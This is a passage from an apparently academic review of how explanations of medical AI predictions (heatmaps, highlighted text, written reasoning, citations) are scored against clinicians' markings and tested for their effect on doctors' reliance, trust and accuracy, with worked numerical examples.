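An explanation can reach high coverage simply by highlighting more of the film, so coverage means little unless the analyst also reports how much of the film was highlighted. The 80% coverage in the example is four times what 20 random cells would achieve on average, but 80% from an explanation that highlights 75 cells would be barely better than chance.

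Other scores use the whole heatmap instead of a fixed number of cells. Pixel average precision ranks the pixels from hottest to coolest and averages the precision at each marked pixel. A random heatmap scores about the fraction of the film that clinicians marked, here 10%. Contrast heat is the average heat inside the marked area minus the average outside it. To see whether this difference is unusual, software shifts the marked area to random positions and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is 0.40 and the shifted ones average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the z-score is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.13 = 2.3.

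Random positions are an easy baseline to beat because disease doesn't appear at random positions. The heart is in nearly the same place on every film, so a method that highlighted the middle of the chest for every patient would score well on enlarged hearts. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used a more demanding baseline when they compared radiologists' eye movements with their ellipses. The gaze recorded on each film had a correlation of 0.380 with the ellipses, while the average gaze map over all films reached 0.326. Heatmaps can be checked in a similar way, by scoring each one against a different patient's markings for the same finding. If the score hardly drops, the heatmap shows only where the finding usually is.

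The best score an analyst can reasonably expect depends on how well clinicians agree. The five REFLACX radiologists read their shared films in two rounds and discussed some of their disagreements between rounds. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, measures their agreement on whether a finding was present. IoU measures how much their ellipses overlap on films where at least two radiologists rated the finding as possible or more likely.

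| Finding | Kappa, round 1 | Kappa, round 2 | IoU, round 1 | IoU, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 0.56 | 0.55 | 75% | 75% |
| Consolidation | 0.36 | 0.50 | 36% | 37% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 29% | 37% |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.22 | 0.10 | 25% | 36% |

An explanation with an IoU of 36% would match a radiologist's ellipse for edema about as well as another radiologist's ellipse does, but the same score would be poor for an enlarged heart. The edema figures come from only 11 films in each round.

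The readers in *CheXthought* agreed much better about edema, with a kappa of 0.71, but their kappa for pneumonia was only 0.30. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because in *CheXthought* software extracted the findings from the readers' spoken reasoning. Many of those readers also referred to the patient's history, which the REFLACX radiologists didn't receive.

Scores for text need different rules, because a phrase can appear several times and nearby words may be as helpful. Beckh and colleagues sort explanations into five groups. An exact match has the same words as the reference. A proximate match includes at least one word of every marked phrase, and any extra words are within 10 tokens of a marked phrase. A partial match misses a marked phrase entirely or includes words farther away. The other two groups are no match and an empty explanation.

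These rules suit long hospital records, but the invented patient's note has only six words, "shortness of breath, known heart failure". If a clinician marks "known heart failure", an explanation that highlights "failure" and "shortness" counts as a proximate match, because no word is far from any other. Only exact matching is a demanding test for a note this short.

### Heatmaps on chest films

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps from seven methods with areas that radiologists outlined on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them located disease significantly worse than human experts did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident. Saporta and colleagues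 note that it is difficult to know whether a badly placed heatmap is due to the model or the heatmap method.

In a newer comparison, Qin and colleagues used LEMON to explain CaMCheX's predictions from a frontal film, a note and vital signs, and compared the film part of each explanation with the radiologists' ellipses in REFLACX. They used the eight superpixels with the largest positive weights. Precision here is the share of each superpixel that lies inside the ellipses, averaged across superpixels in proportion to their weights. All the figures except the hit rate are medians.

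| Finding | Cases | Coverage | Precision | Pixel average precision | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 24 | 97.2% | 41.2% | 0.50 | 95.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 11 | 90.4% | 43.4% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 5 | 100% | 62.6% | 0.71 | 100% |
| Atelectasis | 5 | 100% | 23.9% | 0.20 | 100% |

The overall results look good and all passed the thresholds that Qin and colleagues set in advance, though precision passed narrowly (41.2% against 40%). With 97% coverage and 41% precision, the eight superpixels took up roughly 2.4 times the area that radiologists marked. The paper doesn't report what fraction of the film the superpixels took up, so readers can't compare the coverage with what would be expected by chance.

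The hit rate is very lenient, because an explanation counts as a hit if at least 10% of one of its eight superpixels lies inside an ellipse. For atelectasis, the hit rate was 100% even though about three quarters of the weight fell outside the ellipses. Atelectasis passed only the thresholds for coverage and hit rate, the two scores easiest to raise by highlighting a large area. The reference may be part of the problem, since radiologists' ellipses for atelectasis overlap by only about a third.

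The table leaves out edema because there were only three cases. All 21 cases of the other findings were hits, as were 23 of the 24 cases overall, so the one miss must have been an edema case. Subtracting the other findings from the average over all 24 cases (68% film, 26% text and 6% vital signs) gives rough shares for edema of 26% film, 67% text and 8% vital signs, give or take several points because the published averages are rounded. The comparison therefore covered only the film's share, about a quarter of the credit in the explanation, for edema, the diagnosis that the invented patient may have.

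Qin and colleagues had no reference evidence for the text or the vital signs. Their scoring also normalizes each heatmap, so the score would be the same whether the film contributed 1% or 90% of the total.

The case selection also favors good scores. A case qualified only if the model gave the finding a probability of at least 70% and a radiologist had marked it with high certainty. Saporta and colleagues' result on confidence suggests that heatmaps do best on such cases. The study therefore has no evidence on false alarms or missed findings, where a doctor has the most to gain from an explanation.

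Other evaluations choose cases in a similar way. *PulmoX-Net* reports that 95 of 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps agreed fully or partly with where clinicians expected the abnormality to be, but all 100 came from films the model had classified correctly.

The REFLACX comparison also includes no other explanation method, so LEMON's scores could be better or worse than what DIME or MM-SHAP would get. A heatmap of where each finding usually appears would have been a useful baseline. The sample is also small, and a hit rate of 23 out of 24 cases is compatible with a true rate as low as about 79%.

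### Four radiologists and a COVID-19 model

Guarrasi and colleagues compared explanations with the evidence marked by several clinicians, for both a film and clinical data. Their model uses information collected at admission to predict whether a COVID-19 patient's outcome will be mild or severe, where severe means ventilation, intensive care or death. To explain a prediction, software changes the model's internal representation of the patient step by step until the prediction flips, then reconstructs the film and the clinical variables from the changed representation. The parts of the film and the clinical variables that changed most count as most important. The size of the change in each modality's part of the representation gives that modality's importance.

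The table gives the range of agreement over all pairs, measured by correlation across the 96 patients for modality importance and by IoU for the other two rows.

| What they compared | Model with each radiologist | Radiologists with each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of each modality | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Clinical variables | 51% to 55% | 51% to 55% |
| Areas of the film | 60% to 65% | 61% to 63% |

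The explanations agreed with the radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. This is a better result than a high score alone because it accounts for differences between experts. For the clinical variables, an IoU of 53% corresponds to two lists of five sharing between three and four variables. Two random lists of five out of 34 would usually share at most one.

The correlation for modality importance is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model and the radiologists gave the film more weight for the same patients. The correlation would be the same if the model's figure for the film were 20 points higher for every patient. The researchers also converted the radiologists' ratings to shares with a softmax, which exaggerates differences. A radiologist who rated the film 5 and the clinical data 3 would get shares of 88% and 12%.

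Three other methods scored almost the same as the new one. The IoU for areas of the film was 62.8% for the new method, 63.2% for Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one), 62.9% for LIME and 63.1% for SHAP. For clinical variables, the four scores ranged from 52.7% to 53.1%. All four methods may have found the same evidence, or the score may not be sensitive enough to separate them.

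Guarrasi and colleagues' results from retraining the model with only one modality support the second possibility. Accuracy on the 96 patients fell from 76.8% to 74.3% with the film alone and 75.7% with the clinical data alone. The overlap with the radiologists hardly changed, at about 62.6% for the film and 53.3% for the clinical variables. Guarrasi and colleagues take this as a sign that their method still works when a modality is missing. But less accurate models with different inputs had nearly the same overlap, so it was little help in telling the models apart.

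Small differences in these figures should be ignored in any case. The paper reports the radiologists' agreement with each other twice, once alongside the full model and once alongside the retrained ones. The two sets should match, because the radiologists' markings did not depend on the model. But for one pair of radiologists, the overlap on clinical variables is 54.7% in one place and 52.5% in the other.

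The radiologists were also only 69% to 76% accurate, because COVID-19 patients' outcomes are difficult to predict. The model was slightly more accurate. The radiologists' markings therefore include evidence for many predictions that turned out to be wrong, and a model that relied on exactly what they marked might be no better than they were.

### Phrases and written reasons

Beckh and colleagues compared explanations of a coding model with the phrases coders had marked in 61 discharge summaries. In about 80% of 586 cases, the explanation contained at least one marked word, but exact matches were much less common. Two of the researchers read the explanations that contained no marked words and judged that about half meant the same thing as the marked phrases, usually because the model had highlighted the same condition elsewhere in the document.

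The study's selection is almost the opposite of LEMON's, as it includes codes that the model did not predict, which were more than a third of the cases. For these cases, the score measures whether the method can find the words that would support the code even though the model did not predict it. False alarms are missing here too, because coders don't mark evidence for a code that doesn't apply.

Some explanations included drugs, such as "acyclovir" for shingles and, for high blood pressure, "ACE", from the name of a class of drugs that treat it. Beckh and colleagues point out that a drug given after the diagnosis can't explain the diagnosis. The same is true of the diuretic in the invented patient's record. The mismatch with the coders' markings is useful here because it reveals an input that a model shouldn't have if it is used at the time of the decision.

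The researchers compared two versions of the model, one of which was trained to shift its attention weights toward the words that coders had marked. That version's explanations had more exact matches and fewer complete misses, but it was no better at finding the right codes (374 of the 586, against 379 for the other version). The explanation method multiplies the attention weights by a gradient-based score, so training the attention on the markings directly improves the match. Developers can therefore raise agreement with clinicians without making the model more accurate.

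To evaluate written explanations, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a language model's reasons for each diagnosis agreed with the clinicians' reasons in Open-XDDx. Their method, Dual-Inf, has the model list possible diagnoses, recall the typical symptoms of each one and check them against the note. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.446, while a standard method that samples several chains of reasoning scored 0.334. But in a sample of 100 cases, about 76 of Dual-Inf's explanations were missing at least two pieces of evidence for a diagnosis, compared with about 89 for the standard method. This comparison is biased toward Dual-Inf because the researchers drew the sample from cases that the standard method had gotten wrong.

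Recalling typical symptoms makes the reasons more complete, but the model does this after it has generated the diagnosis. The later check can remove a diagnosis with weak support, so the reasons influence the final list. However, they don't show why the model generated the diagnosis.

Sharma and colleagues had three senior radiologists rate reasoning about 300 films from 1 to 5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. For describing where findings were, the human reasoning averaged 4.88, MedGemma 1.5 4.34, GPT-5.2 3.79 and Claude Opus 4.5 3.50. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower on abnormal films (3.42 and 2.96) than on normal ones. Newer models have since been released, but the ratings show that a model can be weakest at locating findings, the part of its explanation a radiologist would use to check it. A high rating wouldn't prove that the model had used the film,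 as the experiments with missing images show.

### What a match or a mismatch shows

People who treat agreement with clinicians as a sign of a good explanation are relying on an argument like this:

1. Clinicians marked the evidence that supports the diagnosis.
2. The model relied on the same evidence.
3. A faithful explanation shows what the model relied on.
4. So a faithful explanation will match the clinicians' markings.

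The conclusion follows, but nobody knows whether the second premise is true, because finding out what the model relied on was the reason for explaining the prediction. Even if all three premises are true, a match doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because a method that highlights the usual site of the disease on every film would also match.

The second premise is false for some models, such as the one that labeled a film as pneumothorax because of a chest tube. A radiologist would mark the edge of the collapsed lung, so a faithful explanation of that prediction has to disagree with the radiologist, and one that agreed would hide the model's reliance on the tube.

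This affects how researchers rank explanation methods. Suppose a model correctly predicts pneumothorax 100 times, 70 times from the edge of the lung and 30 times from a chest tube. One method always highlights what the model used, so it matches the radiologists 70 times. Another highlights the edge of the lung whatever the model used, so it matches 100 times. Ranking by agreement puts the inaccurate method first, though its explanations would hide the model's use of the chest tube in the 30 predictions that a hospital should worry about.

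Agreement can favor the wrong method even when researchers compare methods on a single model, so that the quality of the model can't explain the difference. The two methods in this example explain the same model, and the wrong one still agrees better with the evidence clinicians mark. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers would help reveal the problem, because the second method would still highlight the edge of the lung for a model that had learned nothing.

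Another reply is that agreement is meaningful if the model is known to be good. If swapping the film and erasing the abnormality both change the prediction as they should, the model probably uses the right part of the film, and a method that highlights something else is probably wrong. This is a reasonable way to test explanation methods, but it depends on tests of the model that don't use the explanation. A hospital with those results already knows much of what it wanted to learn from the explanation.

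Some users, such as medical coders, don't need to know what the model relied on. A coder wants to find the sentence that justifies a code to an auditor. A highlighted phrase is useful to the coder if it supports the code, even if the model used something else, so agreement with other coders is the right measure. But a doctor deciding whether to trust the 77% for edema needs to know whether it came from the film or from her own note.

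A mismatch also doesn't prove that the model is bad. The explanation could be inaccurate, as Saporta and colleagues warn. The markings could be incomplete, because clinicians often stop marking once they have enough evidence. The model could be using a real sign that clinicians don't usually mark, as may have happened with the windpipe in COPD. Or the explanation's units could be too coarse, so that a superpixel covers a small abnormality and a lot of healthy lung.

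The analyst can settle some of this by hiding the marked evidence itself. This tests whether the model relied on what clinicians marked and doesn't need an explanation method at all. For the invented patient, suppose the results are:

| Hidden from the model | Edema score | Drop from 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked areas of the film | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unmarked areas of the same size | 1.1 | 0.1 |
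| "Known heart failure" | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| "Shortness of breath" | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Marked areas and "known heart failure" | −1.5 | 2.7 |

The model uses the marked areas of the film, since hiding them lowers the score more than hiding other areas. It relies more on the phrase in the note. Hiding both lowers the score by 2.7, more than the two separate drops added together (1.7), because the two contain overlapping evidence. An explanation that attributes the prediction only to the film would match the radiologist's ellipse but be wrong about the main reason for it. The analyst should repeat the test on the edema score minus the pneumonia score, since the haze may raise both.

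Agreement is easiest to interpret next to the results of the faithfulness tests:

| | Explanation matches the markings | Explanation doesn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the faithfulness tests | The model probably used evidence that clinicians accept | The model probably used something else, and clinicians should check whether it is a shortcut or a real sign |
| Fails the faithfulness tests | The explanation looks right but may hide what the model used | The explanation says little about the model |

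An explanation in the bottom left cell is the most dangerous, because a doctor has no reason to question it.

Researchers can also compare agreement for correct and incorrect predictions. Faithful explanations should often match clinicians' markings less well when the model is wrong, because relying on the wrong evidence is one way to make a mistake. Guarrasi and colleagues show four patients whose explanations fit this pattern, overlapping closely with the radiologist's markings for the two correct predictions and much less for the two incorrect ones. But these are selected examples, and the pattern is less clear for one of the incorrect predictions, where three of the model's top five clinical variables were also on the radiologist's list. If that list also had five variables, the IoU is 43%, not far below the average of 53% for all the patients. Guarrasi and colleagues could have reported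 the average overlap separately for all the correct and all the incorrect predictions.

This comparison is harder for a finding such as edema, because radiologists don't normally draw an ellipse when there is no edema. The low-certainty ellipses in REFLACX partly solve this problem. An ellipse rated "unlikely" marks an area that a radiologist thought could be edema but probably wasn't. If the model wrongly predicts edema for that film and a faithful explanation highlights the same area, the model probably misread an ambiguous shadow, as a person might have. If the explanation highlights a pacemaker or a word in the note, the mistake has a different cause, and better films won't fix it.

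## Measuring what explanations do to clinicians' decisions and trust

An explanation can pass the faithfulness tests and match a radiologist's markings without helping the invented patient's doctor choose a treatment. It can do harm if it persuades a doctor who had correctly suspected pneumonia to treat edema instead. To find out whether an explanation helps or harms, researchers have to give clinicians the model's advice and record what they decide.

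### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure it with two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Uptake of right advice covers the decisions in which the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the clinician switched to the advice.
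- Resistance to wrong advice covers the decisions in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the clinician kept the original answer.

Both rates should be close to 100%. They leave out decisions in which the clinician and the model were both right or both wrong at first.

Suppose doctors see 100 breathless patients who each have either edema or pneumonia. On their own, the doctors are right about 70 patients and the model is right about 80. Both are right about 60, only the doctor is right about 10, only the model is right about 20, and both are wrong about 10. A hospital tries three versions of the software:

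| Version | Right advice taken up | Wrong advice resisted | Final decisions right | Doctors' stated trust (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 12 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 80 | 3.2 |
| With explanation A | 18 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 80 | 4.3 |
| With explanation B | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 86 | 3.2 |

Average accuracy is the same for the first two versions, although explanation A makes doctors give up 8 of the 10 right answers that differed from the model's. Stated trust is highest for explanation A. Only explanation B improves decisions, and it gets the same trust rating as no explanation.

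The difference between the first two versions appears when the model gets worse, for example at a hospital with different X-ray machines. Suppose the model is right about only 60 patients. The doctor and the model are both right about 45, only the doctor is right about 25, and only the model is right about 15. With the same rates of uptake and resistance as before, doctors who see only the prediction make 74 right decisions. Doctors who also see explanation A make about 64, fewer than the 70 they would make without the software.

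### What a sound experiment needs

Researchers need to record each clinician's judgment before showing the model's advice. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a doctor who chose the model's wrong answer followed the advice or would have made the same mistake alone. However, people may improve an answer just by looking at the case again, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this from the effect of the advice. Researchers could measure the effect of a second look by having a control group reconsider each case without advice.

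The advice also has to be wrong in some cases, and the clinicians must not know which ones. If every prediction is right, the most persuasive explanation will always score best.

Finally, some participants should get the prediction with no explanation, because comparing explained advice with no advice mostly measures whether the prediction is useful. The predictions should be identical in both groups, or else the effect of better advice could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

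Resistance can be measured only from decisions in which the doctor was right and the advice was wrong, and there are often few of these. Researchers need about 80 such decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 80% to 60%. In the example above, only 10 of every 100 decisions qualify, so each group needs about 800 decisions in total, such as 40 doctors with 20 cases each. The number needed is higher in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

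### Skin images, lay people and primary care doctors

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a page from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image network classified 10 of each person's 12 images correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help: the network's prediction with its confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a separate vision-language model, wrote the explanations for the network's predictions.

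Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Help | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help that improved accuracy more when the model was right also reduced it more when the model was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the model was right five times out of six. If the effects per image stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone for a model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

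The written explanations seldom invented features. More often, they cited a real warning sign of melanoma that was only partly present or hard to see. One unusual but harmless mole was somewhat asymmetrical, and the explanation presented this as evidence of cancer. A lay reader could confirm the asymmetry in the photograph but might not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Without help, they listed the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With help, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that expertise protects against the model's errors.

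The evidence for this is weak because there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could have changed. Each physician got wrong advice on about 2.5 images, for a total of roughly 380 decisions across all physicians. At their unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have gotten about 44 of these right, or 11 for each kind of help. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis.

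Xu and colleagues also count "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the model got right. Before getting any help, these participants were 65.8% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the other lay people. The definition produces part of this difference, because anyone who misjudges both of the images that the model got wrong counts as deferential, even if they ignored the model.

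In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, Zewe writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, written explanations improved physicians' accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Written explanations did help physicians' confidence match their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without help. For lay people, they made this match worse when the model was wrong.

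### Single answers, lists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 advice on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without help. The others got advice in one of the formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

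| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges come from splitting the cases by whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

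Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice far less often than those shown the list, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot the model's mistakes. But radiologists who got only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely, so the reasoning didn't improve detection over a plain answer. The group with reasoning did better partly because it followed correct advice more often and partly because the advice it received was correct more often.

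The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When the researchers instead kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 90% with the diagnosis alone, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

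The comparison of wrong advice also relies on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong about five cases in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, so some of the differences between formats may come from the particular cases. Spitzer and colleagues did not record radiologists' judgments before showing them the advice, so a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as following it.

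The result for lists is still concerning because a differential diagnosis looks like the more careful format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five feels complete. For the invented patient, a list headed by edema and pneumonia could keep the doctor from considering a blood clot in the lungs.

Xu and colleagues found written explanations the least helpful format for doctors, while Spitzer and colleagues found step-by-step reasoning the most helpful. Differences between the experiments could explain this. In Xu's, GPT-4V wrote about another model's answer and couldn't improve it, whereas in Spitzer's, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses. Spitzer's radiologists could also check the reasoning against a case description, while Xu's primary care physicians had only a photograph. Neither experiment showed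 that written reasoning made doctors better at rejecting wrong answers than a prediction alone did, and neither tested whether the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

### Citations

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks to answer questions and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

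Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Overall, uptake of right advice and resistance to wrong advice were both about 64%. The rates were very different when Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by what the physician thought of the sources:

| Physician's view of the sources | Took up right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
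| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These figures don't prove that citations caused the change. Every physician saw citations, and the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive ones. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already convinced by the answer may have been more likely to find its sources supportive. The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and with 23 cases in the upper row, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

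Relying on the sources was partly sensible. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. Among these, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician found a supportive source and 67% of the time when the physician found none. Physicians who found no support were therefore too reluctant to switch to CORA's answer, rejecting it in 33 of the 50 cases where it was right. Accepting every CORA answer would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, higher than the physicians achieved with its help.

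But none of this helped with the 23 wrong answers that seemed to have support. The physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of those cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that answers the question. Similarly, a model could cite a genuine and relevant heart failure guideline to support edema in the invented patient, but the guideline would contain no evidence about what is on her film.

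### Separate advice from each modality

A doctor might judge the 77% for edema better if the software also showed what the model predicted from each modality alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with used-car prices rather than a clinical task. The 240 participants, adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

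GPT-5.1 judged each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from the two together. All participants saw the advice based on the two together, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the photograph-only and specification-only judgments, some also saw explanations, and some saw both additions.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final decisions right |
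| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate judgments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column appropriate reliance, but it is the same as accuracy. It rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw only the combined advice followed right advice 11.6 percentage points more often than wrong advice. The difference was 12.8 points for participants who saw everything, so they were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants would have scored 75% by always following the model.

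For cars where the separate judgments from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing those judgments made people follow right advice more often (80%, up from 71%) but override wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). When the judgments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its judgments agreed. Agreement was therefore not evidence that the advice was right, but participants seem to have treated it as confirmation. All the judgments came from one model, which can make the same mistake about the photographs and the specifications.

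For the invented patient, the film alone gives a 38% probability of edema and the note alone gives 62%. Displaying both figures would show the doctor that the two sources conflict. The car experiment suggests that many people would ignore the conflict unless the software also explained how often the model is right when its sources disagree. Doctors might respond differently, since they know more about films than most buyers know about cars.

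### Formats that clinicians like

Earlier experiments showed that persuasive explanations can help or harm clinicians' decisions. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians advice about chest films, explained either by marking the relevant area on the patient's film or by showing a typical example of the diagnosis. Marking the film led to better decisions when the advice was right, but physicians also accepted that advice faster whether it was right or wrong. Kayser and colleagues (2024) tested text, heatmaps and the two combined on 85 healthcare practitioners. Text alone led to over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it.

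Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 people to rate eight formats for explaining a chest X-ray diagnosis, and a version with no explanation. Most were doctors and 15% were medical students. The best-rated format was a box drawn around the abnormality with a written report. It scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for a heatmap.

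Participants also diagnosed one case with correct advice and one with wrong advice in each format. Across all formats, they trusted half of the wrong diagnoses. Even with the best-rated format, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. A careful reader could have caught the error in one sample explanation, where the model's diagnosis is atelectasis but the report describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs.

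There was one wrong case per format, so the figures for individual formats are rough. Half the advice was wrong, far more than doctors would tolerate from a real product, and participants may have become more suspicious as the study went on.

The recent experiments each lack something that a sound design needs:

| Study | Participants | Advice without explanation | First judgment recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
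| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people, 153 physicians | Yes | For half of them |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Yes | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | No | Yes |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 lay people, not a clinical task | Yes | No |
| Wagner and Schlippe | 33 doctors and students | Yes | None reported |

### What the reviews found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

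About 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria, and the median study had 10 clinicians. Some reported improvements in decisions also come from comparing explained advice with no advice, so they include the effect of the advice itself. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's extra 0.8 points could easily be chance, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.

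*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, and its results were less favorable. Explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and made no difference in three. They improved performance in five studies, worsened it in two and made no difference in six. So the common finding that explanations raise trust holds for the mostly small studies in the first review, but not clearly for the larger ones.

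Lower trust can also be a good result. In two of the studies where trust fell, the explanation accompanied wrong advice, so clinicians were right to become more doubtful. Averaging trust ratings over all cases hides this. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust" and measuring clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. Only 5 of their 45 studies measured all three.

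Two studies of melanoma diagnosis show that explanations can affect trust and decisions differently. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

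### How trust can rise without better detection of errors

When an explanation makes people follow advice more often, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. For a yes/no decision, it is

change in accuracy = a × R − (1 − a) × W

where a is the share of advice that is right, R is the increase in how often people follow right advice, and W is the increase in how often they follow wrong advice. In the car experiment, the separate judgments and explanations together gave R = 9.6 points and W = 8.4 points. With a = 0.75, accuracy rises by 5.1 points. With the same R and W and a model that was right only 40% of the time, accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. People can therefore trust the advice more and make better decisions on average while catching fewer of its errors.

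An explanation helps people detect errors only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and 90% of its explanations look convincing whether it is right or wrong. A convincing explanation then doesn't help the doctor judge the advice, which still has an 80% chance of being right. If the share is still 90% for right advice but only 40% for wrong advice, a convincing explanation raises the chance to 90%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 40%.

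Many explanations are of the first kind. "Hazy opacities in both lower lungs and an enlarged heart" would accurately describe the invented patient's film even if she had pneumonia on top of long-standing heart failure. A doctor who checks the sentence against the film will find it correct and may think they have checked the diagnosis too. Eye-tracking research that Ud Din and colleagues cite found that physicians didn't look at heatmaps more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

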